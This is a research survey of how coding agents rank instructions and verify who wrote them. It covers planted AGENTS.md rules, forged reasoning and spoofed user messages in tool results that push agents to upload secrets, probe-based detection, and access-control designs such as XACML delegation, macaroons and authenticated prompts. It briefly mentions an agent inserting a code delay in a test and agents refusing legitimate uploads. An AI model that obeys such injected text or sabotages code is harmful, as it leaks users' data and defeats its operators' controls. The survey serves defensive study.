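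Message roles provide too few levels for the company in the example. In Claude Code, the security team, the maintainer, the developer and the skill's publisher all share the user role, so even a model that ranks roles perfectly cannot rank these four.

Zhang and colleagues propose writing a rank beside each instruction and explaining the order at the start of the prompt, for example that privilege 1 overrides privilege 2. Their benchmark, ManyIH-Bench, has 853 tasks with up to 12 ranks. In the coding tasks, the model gets a small programming problem and 12 style instructions, many of which conflict. It passes only if the program works and the code follows the highest-ranking instruction in every conflict.

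The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks, or 46.8% with the ranks written in a different format. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%, although OpenAI had reported more than 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two levels. One mistake fails the whole task, so these pass rates are lower than the models' success rates on single conflicts. Some of the benchmark's instructions and checks may also be faulty, but the researchers estimate that a model could score at least about 80%.

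Models did worse as the number of ranks and conflicts grew, even when the number of winning instructions stayed the same. More reasoning helped. GPT-5.4 went from 16% on the coding tasks with no reasoning to 61% at the high setting. But small changes to the rank numbers, which kept their order and so should not have mattered, changed the result on at least 8% of the coding tasks for five of the six models tested.

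The benchmark tests whether models obey ranks that a trusted party has already assigned. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that in a real deployment, an outsider who knew the format could write a high rank beside a malicious instruction.

### How models infer a role

To rank messages, a model must first identify where each one begins and which role it has. The model receives the whole conversation as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The software that prepares this sequence separates messages with special tokens and writes each message's role beside them. If a web page contains an imitation of a special token, the software breaks it into ordinary tokens, so an outsider cannot insert the real one.

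A model that relied only on the real markers would therefore never mistake a tool result for a user's message. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) proved that a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, needs only two layers to identify roles this way. But training does little to teach a model this method, because in ordinary conversations users write requests and tools return data, so the model can identify the role just as well from the content.

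Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models do rely on such cues. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The training data consisted of identical passages of web text inside different role markers, so the probe could learn only what the markers did to the activations. For each token *t*, the probe estimates the probability that the model represents it as user text:

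Userness(*t*) = *P*(user | *h*<sub>*t*</sub>)

Here *h*<sub>*t*</sub> is the model's activation at that token. The researchers defined similar measures for the other roles, including the model's private reasoning before it answers.

They then moved the user's text from 200 real conversations into tool results. The text still sounded like a user, and four open-weight models still represented it as user text, with Userness staying between 76% and 88%. If the markers determined the role, Userness should have fallen to nearly zero.

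To test the effect on behaviour, the researchers asked an agent to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. Most models followed the command in 0% to 2% of attempts. When the page also contained forged reasoning, which imitated the model's own and justified the upload, they followed it in 56% to 70%. In separate tests with harmful requests in chat, absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones. Rewriting the forged reasoning in a different style, while keeping its argument, reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 10%. The style seems to have influenced the models more than the argument did.

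A plain statement about the source can have a similar effect. Ye and colleagues wrapped one upload command in 212 templates, some of which labeled the text that followed as coming from the user. These templates made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% by Userness. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed the command 2% of the time in the lowest-Userness group and 70% in the highest.

These statements claimed a message role, whereas the planted AGENTS.md claims the approval of a security team. Two experiments that Laddha and colleagues cite are closer to the AGENTS.md case. In one, by Geng and colleagues, phrases such as "CEO requires" in a user message influenced models more than the system role did. In the other, by Kumar and Chopra, notes attributed to a "verified source" backed wrong answers to trivia questions and overturned 45% to 88% of correct answers in seven of eight models.

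Ye and colleagues' probes also found that the later a passage appeared in the input, the less the model represented it as system text. Inserting extra system markers made no difference. An organisation's rule near the end of a long system prompt may therefore lose some of its priority.

Ye and colleagues conclude that style influences models more than the markers do, but the extent varies by model. When Edelman and colleagues asked models directly whether a passage came from a tool result, imitation markers fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. GPT-5.4 had the opposite weakness. An attacker can forge both kinds of cue and combine them.

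### Forged user messages and a way to detect them

Edelman and colleagues tested that combination, which they call role spoofing, on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks for studying prompt injection. They inserted text into a tool result to imitate both a message boundary and a user request. Models refuse some of AgentDojo's malicious tasks no matter who asks, so the researchers also had the real user request each one and compared how often the models complied in each case.

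GPT-5.4 carried out 49.8% of the malicious tasks for the real user and 47.8% for the forged one. Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6% and 29.7%, a difference within the margin of error. Neither model clearly distinguished the real user from the forged one. Claude Opus 4.8 distinguished them somewhat better, carrying out 34.8% of the tasks for the real user and 22.0% for the forged one.

In these tests, the attacker could put any characters into the tool result. Harnesses often rewrite quotation marks and line breaks in tool results, which can spoil the forgery. AgentDojo's default format does this, and with it the forgery still succeeded on GPT-5.4 at 87% of the real user's rate but failed on Claude Opus 5. With JSON, another common format, it succeeded on both, at 83% and 84%.

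The outsider in the example could put such a forgery in a bug report to tell the agent, apparently on the developer's behalf, to save the claim about drop.example in its memory. The forged message would carry only the user's authority, but the text version of O also carries only that authority in Claude Code.

Edelman and colleagues also developed a way to detect the attack. The software that runs a model has a record of every message's true role, and a probe can estimate which role the model assigns to the text. If the model represents part of a tool result as coming from someone other than the tool, the software can raise an alarm. The researchers trained their probe on conversations made of random tokens, which contained no attacks. It separated ordinary conversations from spoofed ones almost perfectly on test cases that weren't used in training. With false alarms held below 1%, it caught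 more attacks than probes trained on actual injections, and it required little extra computation.

A simpler method was to ask the model who had sent each passage. This worked until the attacker added a line telling the model how to answer. The answers from Gemma 4 31B then exposed almost none of the forgeries, and those from Qwen3.5-27B exposed a quarter.

A company that uses a closed model cannot install the probe itself, because only whoever runs the model can read its activations. Edelman and colleagues note that Anthropic already describes using probes to flag injected instructions for Claude Opus 5. But a role probe would not react to the planted AGENTS.md when Claude Code loads it, because there is no mismatch to detect. The harness labels the file as user text, and the model represents it that way too.

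### How much training can improve

Models have become better at resisting instructions in tool results. In the tests by McCauley and colleagues, GPT 5.4 passed 97% of the tool scenarios, up from 89% for GPT 5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed all of them in five runs. Some of this improvement probably comes from training on the hierarchy. A company choosing a model for its agents has good reason to prefer one that scores well.

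However, a high score on one set of injections doesn't guarantee resistance to another. McCauley and colleagues built their injections from templates, some with formatting that resembled a message boundary. Edelman and colleagues used more elaborate forgeries, including a fake reply from the model and a fake tool call, and these worked on Claude models released after Opus 4.6.

Edelman and colleagues tested how far training carries over by training two copies of Qwen3.5-27B to recognise the true source of a passage, one against misleading content and the other against imitation markers. Each copy did very well on new examples of the forgery it had trained on. The copy trained on imitation markers did not improve against misleading content. The copy trained on misleading content improved slightly against a few imitation markers, to at most 36% accuracy, but not against imitations of Qwen's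 own format.

Ye and colleagues also object to training models to recognise attacks, because a model that refuses uploads that look dangerous will also refuse some that the user wants, and the model's judgement then replaces the user's authority. A model that could reliably identify the source of each request would not face this trade-off. Edelman and colleagues accept that training on more kinds of forgery might eliminate role spoofing in future models, but they consider this solution brittle, because the model may learn the new examples without learning the rule behind them. The correct rule is simple enough for a two-layer network, so the failure seems to come from training rather than from a permanent limit.

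### Why a correct ranking cannot verify an author

A model that always recognised the real markers and always followed the higher-ranking message would be able to identify the role the harness had given a piece of text, but not whether that role was correct or who had written the text.

A model's reply depends on its context and on chance. Suppose the maintainer writes a sentence in AGENTS.md, and in another case an outsider puts the same sentence in the same place. The harness builds the same context *c* in both cases, so the model draws its reply from the same distribution, *P*(reply | *c*), and is exactly as likely to obey the outsider as the maintainer. More training can change that probability, but it changes it equally for both.

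In practice, the two contexts often differ, and a capable model can use the differences. It may find it odd that an outside software package contains decisions attributed to the company's security team. The harness may show the model the file's path, or the model may run a command to look up who last changed the file. But the outsider chooses the wording and will avoid obvious oddities. The path and the file's history help only if they come from the harness or another trusted program whose output the outsider's text cannot imitate.

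McCauley and colleagues make a similar distinction for tools that have real authority. A company can instruct its agent to obey a program that checks permissions. The agent then has a reason to follow the program's decisions, but software outside the model has to make sure that they come from that program. A document presented as containing such a decision doesn't gain authority just by appearing in a tool result. Zhang and colleagues also leave this work to the software around the model, which would rank each instruction using authenticated facts such as the sender's role or the file's location.

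## How can the right to write rules be granted, passed on and checked?

Software outside the model can accept or reject a rule based on its author only if someone has stated which authors may write which rules. In access control, the branch of computer security that deals with who may do what, such a statement is called an administrative policy, meaning a policy about who may write policies rather than who may perform actions. Designers of operating systems and company networks have worked on administrative policies since the 1970s, and researchers have begun to adapt their methods to agents.

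### Deciding, enforcing and administering

XACML (eXtensible Access Control Markup Language) is a standard language for access policies. Version 3.0, which the standards body OASIS issued in 2013, divides access control among several components. A policy enforcement point controls access to a resource, such as a network connection. It sends each request to a policy decision point, which evaluates the policies that apply. The decision point returns Permit, Deny, NotApplicable if no policy matches the request, or Indeterminate if an error prevents an answer. The enforcement point then allows or blocks the action. A policy administration point creates the policies and supplies them to the decision point.

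When the example's coding agent tries to upload a file, the sandbox that can block the connection is the enforcement point, and the code that checks the host against the rules is the decision point. The security team's tool for editing managed settings is an administration point. A repository from which the harness loads permissions is also an administration point, even if nobody intended it to be.

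This division is still in use. Altinn, the Norwegian government's platform for digital services, describes its version in *The XACML decision model*, and a 2024 draft of XACML 4.0 from OASIS keeps all three components. But the decision point relies on the administration point for its policies, and it will apply a forged policy just as it would a genuine one. XACML 2.0 did not cover who may create a policy, but OASIS took up that question in an extension to version 3.0.

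### Trusted, issued and administrative policies

The extension, OASIS's *XACML v3.0 Administration and Delegation Profile Version 1.0* (2014), is meant to let a company divide policy writing among several people, each responsible for certain resources, and to let users grant temporary rights, as when a manager lets a colleague approve expenses during a holiday.

Under the profile, a policy may name its issuer. A policy that names no issuer is a trusted policy, and the decision point uses it without checking its origin. If a policy does name an issuer, the decision point must trace the issuer's authority back to a trusted policy before using it, a process called reduction. A genuine signature from the issuer doesn't replace reduction, because the issuer also needs the authority to write the policy.

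An administrative policy authorises someone to issue policies about certain situations, each defined by a combination of requester, resource, action and other circumstances. The right to write a policy is separate from the right to act under it, so a company can let maintainers write upload rules without letting them upload anything, or the reverse.

### The reduction search

The decision point performs reduction for each access request. OASIS's 2010 draft of the profile gives the construction in numbered steps, which amount to the following:

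1. The decision point evaluates all the policies against the request. It discards any issued policy that does not apply.
2. For each issued policy that returned Permit, it creates an administrative request, which asks whether this issuer may write a policy permitting this action. The request contains the original requester, resource and action, relabelled as the situation under discussion, and adds the issuer as the "delegate".
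3. It evaluates the administrative request against the other policies. If one of them returns Permit, that policy authorises the first, and the decision point records a link between them.
4. If the authorising policy has an issuer of its own, the decision point repeats the check for that issuer.
5. If the links lead to a trusted policy, the original Permit counts. Otherwise the decision point discards it before combining the remaining verdicts, as if the policy did not exist.

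The decision point checks a Deny in the same way but with separate links, so a company can authorise someone to write permissions without authorising them to write prohibitions. It also checks policies that return Indeterminate, because otherwise an outsider could write a deliberately faulty policy to trigger the enforcement point's error handling, which in some systems allows the action.

An administrative policy can also set a maximum delegation depth. The decision point counts the policies on the path, starting with the one it is checking and leaving out the policy that sets the limit. It abandons the path if the count exceeds the limit.

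### Reduction in the company example

Suppose the security team writes O as a trusted policy that denies uploads to hosts outside the approved list. It also writes a trusted administrative policy, W, which lets members of the maintainers group issue policies that permit the company's agents to upload to approved hosts. W has a maximum delegation depth of 1.

An agent asks to upload a file to ci.example. The maintainer's rule M returns Permit and has the maintainer as its issuer, so the decision point checks whether the maintainer may write a policy permitting this upload. W returns Permit because the maintainer belongs to the group and the host is on the list. W has no issuer, so the search ends there and the decision point takes M into account.

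The table compares this with three other cases. In the last, the maintainer has written their own administrative policy letting a developer write upload rules, and the developer has done so.

| Rule | Recorded issuer | Requested host | Path found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, permitting ci.example | Maintainer | ci.example | M, then W | Counts |
| M, altered to permit every host | Maintainer | drop.example | None, because W covers only approved hosts | Discarded |
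| Planted rule permitting drop.example | The package's publisher | drop.example | None | Discarded |
| Developer's rule permitting ci.example | Developer | ci.example | Developer's rule, maintainer's administrative policy, then W | Discarded: two policies before W, limit of one |

Authority depends on the request, so the decision point can accept a policy for one upload and discard it for another. The altered M still counts when the agent asks to upload to ci.example. This also solves part of the freshness problem. If the security team removes ci.example from the approved list, M stops counting at the next request, even though nobody has edited M.

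A maintainer may also leave the team after writing M. OASIS requires a decision point to handle such changes in one of two ways. It can use the issuer's attributes as they are at the time of the request, so M becomes invalid when the maintainer leaves, or as they were when the policy was issued, so M remains valid. A company that wants departures to take effect immediately needs the first option, but rules that a team still depends on may then stop working without notice.

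### What reduction takes for granted

The decision point discards the planted rule because the table records its true issuer. If the harness loaded the file with no issuer, the decision point would treat it as trusted and never check it. OASIS therefore requires whoever loads policies to authenticate each policy's issuer first. A harness that adopted this design would have to attach an issuer to everything it finds in a repository or package, and could not rely on the issuer named in the file.

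Reduction still limits the damage from some forgeries. If the outsider passed as the maintainer, W would authorise only rules about approved hosts, so a rule about drop.example would fail. This limit would not apply to an outsider who could pass as the security team and add trusted policies.

The method also needs rules that a program can compare with a request. If M is a sentence in AGENTS.md, the decision point has no separate fields for the host and the action. The company could move permissions like M into structured settings and keep AGENTS.md for advice about the code. Or it could apply reduction to the file as a whole and check only whether its last editor had the right to change it. The second check is much coarser, because an authorised editor can put any sentence in the file.

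The depth limit is easy to get around. OASIS acknowledges that it cannot be enforced strictly, because a person who holds a right can exercise it on someone else's behalf. The maintainer can commit the developer's rule under their own name, and the decision point will accept it. The company may be content with that if the maintainer has reviewed the rule, but nobody will have reviewed a rule that the maintainer's agent committed after reading a stranger's bug report. The limit also has no effect on delegation inside a nested group of policies, because the outer search does not cover that delegation.

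Even rules that never reduce can slow the decision point down. An outsider who can add policies to the repository can write complicated conditions or deep nesting, and in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the depth of nesting.

### The committee's doubts about the profile

Members of the committee that wrote the profile disagreed about its design. In *Administration & Delegation*, an August 2014 message to the OASIS committee's mailing list, Steven Legg called the mechanism "too difficult to use in practice". He gave the example of a user who wants to delegate all their rights to a colleague. The policy is very simple, but the user must place it in every policy set where the colleague might write policies, including any set created later. A company that kept a separate policy set for each repository would have to do the same with W.

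Legg had first proposed dropping the search graph and checking administrative requests recursively, the same way as access requests. With *N* policies, the worst case would take roughly *N*! steps, compared with about *N*<sup>2</sup> for the graph. For ten policies, that is about 3.6 million steps against 100. The worst case arises only if every administrative policy authorises every other policy, an arrangement Legg considered dysfunctional. Nobody had data on typical cases, however. Legg then suggested a compromise, letting an administrative policy also cover any policy sets nested inside its own. The draft OASIS published that November still builds the graph from the policies of a single set.

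Erik Rissanen, an editor of the profile, replied in September in OASIS's *A & D Profile* thread that a shared pool of administrative policies could let one part of a large organisation interfere with another. Rissanen had seen no market demand for the feature, so did not consider the matter pressing. Hal Lockhart, the other editor, found it hard to understand what Permit and Deny mean in an administrative policy. In the same thread in October, Legg thought recursive checking was NP-complete, meaning that it belongs to a class of problems with no known fast general method. Rissanen thought this had been true only of early drafts, which allowed conditions on the intermediate people in a chain.

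Some access policies permit whatever they do not explicitly deny. In OASIS's *Policy Labelling* thread in 2012, Rissanen accepted that if such a policy also matches administrative requests, it would return Permit when the decision point checks whether a stranger may write policies. Legg's concern was that the policy is reasonable when written and becomes dangerous only when someone adds issued policies to the same set. Another member complained on the OASIS list that the discussion's two main participants seemed unclear about each other's proposals.

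These objections concern the cost and usability of a general system for large organisations. The company in the example has one administrative policy and a depth limit of 1, so its harness could check a rule by looking up the author's group and the host. The remark about demand was also made before agents loaded rules from repositories and strangers' packages.

### Authority carried in credentials

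In XACML, the decision point collects the policies. Other systems let the requester present credentials, which are signed statements that together establish its authority. In KeyNote and SPKI (Simple Public Key Infrastructure), both from 1999, the holder of one cryptographic key signs a statement granting certain rights to another key, whose holder may be able to pass them on in the same way.

A KeyNote verifier starts from a local policy that needs no signature, much like a trusted policy in XACML, and checks whether the credentials link that policy to the key that made the request. An SPKI certificate has a yes-or-no field for whether the recipient may pass the rights on. An SPKI verifier intersects the rights in successive certificates, so a chain never grants more than any single certificate in it.

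Macaroons, which researchers at Google introduced in 2014, achieve a similar effect without public keys. A service creates a token by applying a keyed hash function, HMAC, to an identifier *n* with a secret key *k*. Anyone who holds the token can add a restriction *c*, called a caveat:

*s*<sub>0</sub> = HMAC(*k*, *n*)

*s*<sub>1</sub> = HMAC(*s*<sub>0</sub>, *c*)

The holder passes on *s*<sub>1</sub> and the caveat but keeps *s*<sub>0</sub>. The recipient can add further caveats in the same way but cannot remove *c*, because that would require working out *s*<sub>0</sub> from *s*<sub>1</sub>. The service has *k*, so it can recompute the chain and check each caveat. Attenuation means passing on authority in a form that others can narrow but not widen. A developer with a token for all approved hosts could add the caveat "only ci.example" before handing it to the agent, and no text the agent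 reads could remove that caveat.

### The confused deputy

Limited credentials also help with a problem that Norm Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). He recounts an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold computing time on shared machines. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write to any file there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user wasn't allowed to write there, but the compiler was, and it overwrote the billing data.

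The compiler had authority from two sources, the operators and the user, and could not indicate which it was using for a given file. Hardy notes that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became wrong when the operators gave the compiler its extra permission. Checking file names would have been a poor remedy, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users had legitimate reasons to write there.

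Hardy's solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and authorises its use. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not get the compiler to write to it, even if they knew its name.

A coding agent is in a similar position, because an outsider can supply the name of a file or host while the developer's account supplies the permission. The same confusion can occur when the agent writes rules. If a bug report leads a maintainer's agent to add a line to AGENTS.md, the repository records the maintainer as the author. Reduction would then trace the line to W and accept it if it concerned an approved host. To prevent this, the company could give the agent a separate identity that W does not authorise.

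Capabilities could also limit which host the agent connects to. The harness could give the agent a connection to ci.example and no way to open others, so the agent couldn't connect to drop.example even if it followed the planted text. It could still send the wrong file to ci.example.

### Whether a right can leak later

Reduction shows whether an issuer has authority for the current request. The security team may also want to know whether a series of permitted changes could later give an outsider the right to write upload rules. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no algorithm can answer this kind of question for every system.

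Their model is a table with a row for each subject, such as a user or a program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Subjects can also be objects. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A fixed set of commands changes the table. A command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, a command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. A starting table is unsafe for a right *r* if some sequence of commands can put *r* in a cell that did not contain it.

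Harrison and colleagues proved the result by showing that such a table can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each cell of the machine's tape becomes a subject, and each subject "owns" the next, which keeps them in order. Rights represent the symbols on the tape and the machine's current state. Each instruction of the machine becomes a command that exchanges some rights for others, and another command creates a new subject when the machine needs more tape. The right that represents the machine's final state appears in the table exactly when the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether it will reach its final state, so none can determine for every table whether the right will leak.

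The result doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular system is safe. It rules out a universal checker, and Harrison and colleagues also showed that some individual systems have no checker that works for all their starting tables. Restrictions on the commands can make the question answerable:

- If each command performs only one operation, an algorithm exists. Harrison and colleagues considered such systems too limited to be realistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in a related proof about the difficulty of this case, and presented a correction.
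- If no command can create subjects or objects, the question is decidable but PSPACE-complete, which means that the time required probably grows too fast for large systems.
- Some specific designs are much easier to check. According to O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented one in 1976 for which the checking time grows only in proportion to the size of the system.

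The company's arrangement is easy to analyse because it is restricted. If W is the only administrative policy, its depth limit is 1 and only the security team can change it, then every author of a valid upload rule belongs to the maintainers group. The team needs to check only who can join that group or act as a member. An agent that can start other agents, install skills and edit its own configuration is closer to the general model, in which subjects create other subjects and grant them rights. An organisation that wants to predict where authority can spread has reason to forbid some of these operations, even if each looks harmless alone.

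### Authenticated prompts

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, bring signatures and attenuation to the instructions that an agent generates while it works. A user's request is the root prompt. When the agent turns it into smaller steps, such as searching a file or calling a tool, each step becomes a derived prompt with a parent. An authenticated prompt is the tuple

*P* = (text, id, parent, policy, *σ*)

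where *σ* is a digital signature over the other fields and some metadata:

*σ* = Sign(*H*(text ‖ id ‖ parent ‖ policy ‖ metadata), *K*<sub>agent</sub>)

*H* is a hash function, which reduces the joined fields to a short fingerprint, and *K*<sub>agent</sub> is the agent's private key. If anyone changes a field, the signature no longer matches. Each derived prompt also carries its lineage, which is the identifier, text and signature of both its parent and the root. An enforcement point can use the parent to check the chain, and an optional language model can compare the new step with the user's original request.

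A policy has three parts: a set *A* of allowed resources, a set *D* of denied resources, and constraints *C*, such as a limit on the number of requests. The child's policy is the intersection of the parent's, the tool's and the organisation's:

*A*<sub>child</sub> = *A*<sub>parent</sub> ∩ *A*<sub>tool</sub> ∩ *A*<sub>org</sub>

*D*<sub>child</sub> = *D*<sub>parent</sub> ∪ *D*<sub>tool</sub> ∪ *D*<sub>org</sub>

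*C*<sub>child</sub> = the most restrictive of *C*<sub>parent</sub>, *C*<sub>tool</sub> and *C*<sub>org</sub>

A resource must therefore appear in all three allowed sets, and a denial in any of the three policies excludes it. Suppose a developer asks the agent to publish a release, and the agent derives the step "upload the build". The company has approved both docs.example and ci.example, but its upload tool cannot publish documentation.

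| Policy | Allowed hosts | Denied hosts | Largest upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent (the developer's request) | ci.example, docs.example | drop.example | 50 MB |
| Upload tool | Any | docs.example | 20 MB |
| Organisation | ci.example, docs.example | drop.example | 100 MB |
| Child ("upload the build") | ci.example, docs.example | docs.example, drop.example | 20 MB |

Denials override permissions, so this step can upload only to ci.example, and at most 20 MB. If the planted AGENTS.md leads the model to derive the step "upload the source code to drop.example", the new step inherits the denial and the enforcement point blocks it. A signature check alone would not block it, because the agent signs every step with its own key, so the malicious step also has a valid signature.

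### Why permissions only shrink

Rajagopalan and Rao define the permissions of a prompt as the set of pairs of a resource *r* and an operation *op* that its policy allows:

*π*(*P*) = {(*r*, *op*) : *r* matches *A*, *r* does not match *D*, and *op* satisfies *C*}

The main theorem is that *π*(child) is always a subset of *π*(parent). To prove it, take any pair (*r*, *op*) that the child permits. Then *r* matches the child's allowed set. The parent's allowed set is one of the sets intersected to form the child's, so *r* matches the parent's too. Since *r* does not match the child's denied set, which contains everything in the parent's, it does not match the parent's denied set. The child's constraints are at least as strict as the parent's, so *op* satisfies both. The parent therefore permits the pair. The same argument applies at every step, so no chain of derived prompts can gain a permission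 that its root lacked.

The last part of the proof requires a sensible way to choose the stricter of two constraints. For limits on upload size, the stricter one is the smaller number. If two constraints have no natural order, such as "only on weekdays" and "only from the build server", both must apply.

Two of the other three theorems also follow from the definitions. Denied sets only grow, so a resource that an ancestor denies stays denied, and nothing derived from a root that denies a resource can reach that resource. The remaining theorem, that chain length is limited, holds because the enforcement point rejects prompts beyond a maximum depth.

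The intersection also makes the scheme unsuitable for some tasks that reduction handles. M adds a permission on the maintainer's authority, within the limits set by W. A derived prompt can never add a permission, so the company would have to include ci.example in both the organisation's policy and the root's before the task began. The scheme governs how an agent passes authority to its own steps, but it doesn't determine who may write the original policies. Rajagopalan and Rao call policy authoring the biggest limitation of their work, since the system will enforce an incomplete or mistaken policy exactly as written.

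### Testing the guarantees

The theorems assume that a program the company trusts computes each intersection. If the harness is that program and keeps the signing key, a model that has accepted an outsider's instructions cannot widen its own policy. Rajagopalan and Rao make the stronger claim that even a hostile agent with its own signing key cannot forge a parent's policy or gain permissions.

The published checking procedure supports only part of that claim. It verifies the signature on the agent's request, reads the agent's attached policy, and intersects it with the current policies of the tool and the organisation. It does not check the parent's signature or compare the child's policy with the parent's. The lineage fields don't contain enough information for that comparison anyway, because they include the parent's text and signature but not its policy. The agent also signs the root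 prompt, so a hostile agent could sign a new root with broader permissions. The procedure would still enforce the organisation's ban on drop.example, but not necessarily a developer's narrower instruction to upload nothing during this task. An implementation could close this gap by retrieving and checking every ancestor, and by having the user's device sign the root.

Even a complete check would only limit what an agent can access, so the agent could still use its permissions in ways the user did not intend. An agent allowed to upload to ci.example can upload the wrong file there, and one allowed to edit a program can insert a five-minute delay, as Codex did in NVIDIA's test. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their system does not verify intent or prevent the misuse of legitimate permissions.

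They also protect the agent's stored history, which they call authenticated context. After each tool call, the system computes a new fingerprint from the previous one, the signature on the call and the result:

*H*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = SHA256(*H*<sub>*n*</sub> ‖ *σ*<sub>invocation</sub> ‖ result)

Altering an entry later breaks the chain of fingerprints. Each history belongs to one user or agent, and a sequence number prevents an attacker from reusing old requests. But the history can still contain false claims. If an agent makes an authorised call that returns a bug report falsely claiming the security team's approval, the system records the report with a valid fingerprint because it is the genuine result of that call.

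### How Rajagopalan and Rao measured 100% detection

Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system detected 100% of attacks with no false positives and reduced performance by 1.8%. They list 24 attack variants in six categories: injected instructions, disguised text, gradual changes of meaning, altered history, chains of tool calls and reused requests. They do not give the number of attempts per variant, the models they tested or the legitimate tasks they used to check for false positives. They promise the full evaluation in a later version. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, whose platform the system extends.

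Twenty-four variants are too few to support a claim of complete detection. If they were a random sample of possible attacks and the system stopped every one, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 12%, at 95% confidence. Real attacks are also not a random sample, because attackers look for whatever the defence misses, as the automated search by Wang and colleagues did for rule files. Rajagopalan and Rao describe their six categories as exhaustive but do not prove it, and the categories leave out harmful actions that the policy permits.

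The theorems also do not account for all the detections. A language model that compares a step with the original request is the main defence against the five variants based on changes of meaning, and in one variant three models vote. Rajagopalan and Rao label this layer advisory in their summary, and it could make the same kinds of mistakes as other model-based detectors. Another layer blocks file names that match patterns such as "\*credential\*". That pattern would also block a harmless instructions page named credential-setup.md, so the absence of false positives means little without a description of the legitimate work the system allowed.

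## When rules from different authors conflict, which one wins?

Two authorised authors can write rules that conflict. Reduction discards rules from unauthorised authors, but it keeps both of these. The software then needs a combining algorithm, a fixed method for turning the results of several rules into one decision. The choice of algorithm also determines what an outsider gains if the software accepts a false rule.

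### The standard combining algorithms

OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft successor to XACML 3.0 that no longer depends on XML, keeps the verdicts Permit, Deny, NotApplicable and Indeterminate. It includes these four algorithms for combining them:

- Deny-overrides returns Deny if any rule does. Otherwise it returns Permit if any rule does, unless an error may have hidden a Deny.
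- Permit-overrides returns Permit if any rule does, whatever the others return.
- First-applicable goes through the rules in their listed order and returns the verdict of the first one that applies.
- Deny-unless-permit returns Permit if any rule does and Deny in every other case, including errors.

Older versions of XACML also had only-one-applicable, which accepts a verdict only if exactly one policy applies. If two apply, it returns Indeterminate, even when they agree. OASIS's 2024 draft, *XACML v4.0*, dropped only-one-applicable.

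The algorithms also differ when no rule applies to a request. Suppose the company's agent asks to upload to docs.example, which is on the approved list and isn't mentioned in the maintainer's rule M, so neither O nor M applies. Deny-unless-permit refuses the upload, while the other four algorithms return NotApplicable and leave the decision to the enforcement point. Li, Wang and colleagues (2009), in *Access Control Policy Combining*, describe the kinds of enforcement point in XACML 2.0. A deny-based one refuses the request if the result is NotApplicable or Indeterminate, and a permit-based one allows it. The standard doesn't define the behaviour of a third kind.

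### A planted rule under each algorithm

Suppose the harness accepts the outsider's planted rule without checking who issued it. An outsider who wants the company's source code would write a rule that permits everything. When the agent asks to upload to drop.example, O returns Deny, M returns NotApplicable and the planted rule returns Permit.

The outsider may instead plant a rule that denies everything, to disrupt the company's work. When the agent asks to upload to ci.example, O does not apply because the host is on the approved list. M returns Permit, and the planted rule returns Deny.

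| Algorithm | Upload to drop.example, planted rule permits everything | Upload to ci.example, planted rule denies everything | What the outsider can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Deny | Deny | Obstruction |
| Permit-overrides | Permit | Permit | Access |
| First-applicable | Deny if O comes first, Permit if the planted rule does | Permit if M comes first, Deny if the planted rule does | Either, by controlling the order |
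| Only-one-applicable | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | Obstruction, or access if the enforcement point lets errors through |
| Deny-unless-permit | Permit | Permit | Access |

The company wants the first upload refused and the second allowed. Only first-applicable can produce both results, and only if the harness lists the company's own rules ahead of the planted one. To order them reliably, the harness would have to determine who wrote each rule.

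Deny-overrides stops a planted rule from permitting an action only if another rule forbids that action. If the planted rule permits everything and the agent asks to upload to docs.example, no other rule applies, so the result changes from NotApplicable to Permit. Deny-overrides also gives a veto to anyone who can add a rule. A developer whose agent keeps refusing legitimate uploads may switch the checks off, which would help an outsider who wants access.

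No combining algorithm can make up for a missing authorship check, because it receives only the rules' verdicts, not who wrote them. If the harness removes the planted rule first, deny-overrides gives the company the result it wants in both cases.

### Who chooses the algorithm

In February 2005, while OASIS was still working out how delegation would fit into XACML, Erik Rissanen described two problems in *Policy combining and delegation*, a message to the committee's mailing list. One was that until the decision point has verified an issuer's authority, "we don't know what the policy really evaluates to". Rissanen's experimental version of delegation, built on XACML's existing extension points, therefore could not combine policies in the normal way. It collected a list of authority checks, and a separate component ran them and combined the results.

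Rissanen considered the other problem more fundamental. If several people issue conflicting policies, someone has to decide whose policy takes priority, and it is not obvious who should decide. This isn't a problem within a single policy, because the issuer knows how the rules are meant to fit together and can choose the algorithm for combining them. In a follow-up, Rissanen extended this reasoning to a set of policies from one issuer. The problem arises only when the decision point combines policies from different authorities. Rissanen tentatively suggested that the owner of the decision point should choose the algorithm, and should avoid ones that depend on order if policies arrive in an unpredictable order.

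In the example, the security team would choose the algorithm for company laptops. The maintainer could still decide how M interacts with the maintainer's other rules, but not how it interacts with O. In practice, the harness vendor builds in most of these choices and gives administrators a few settings.

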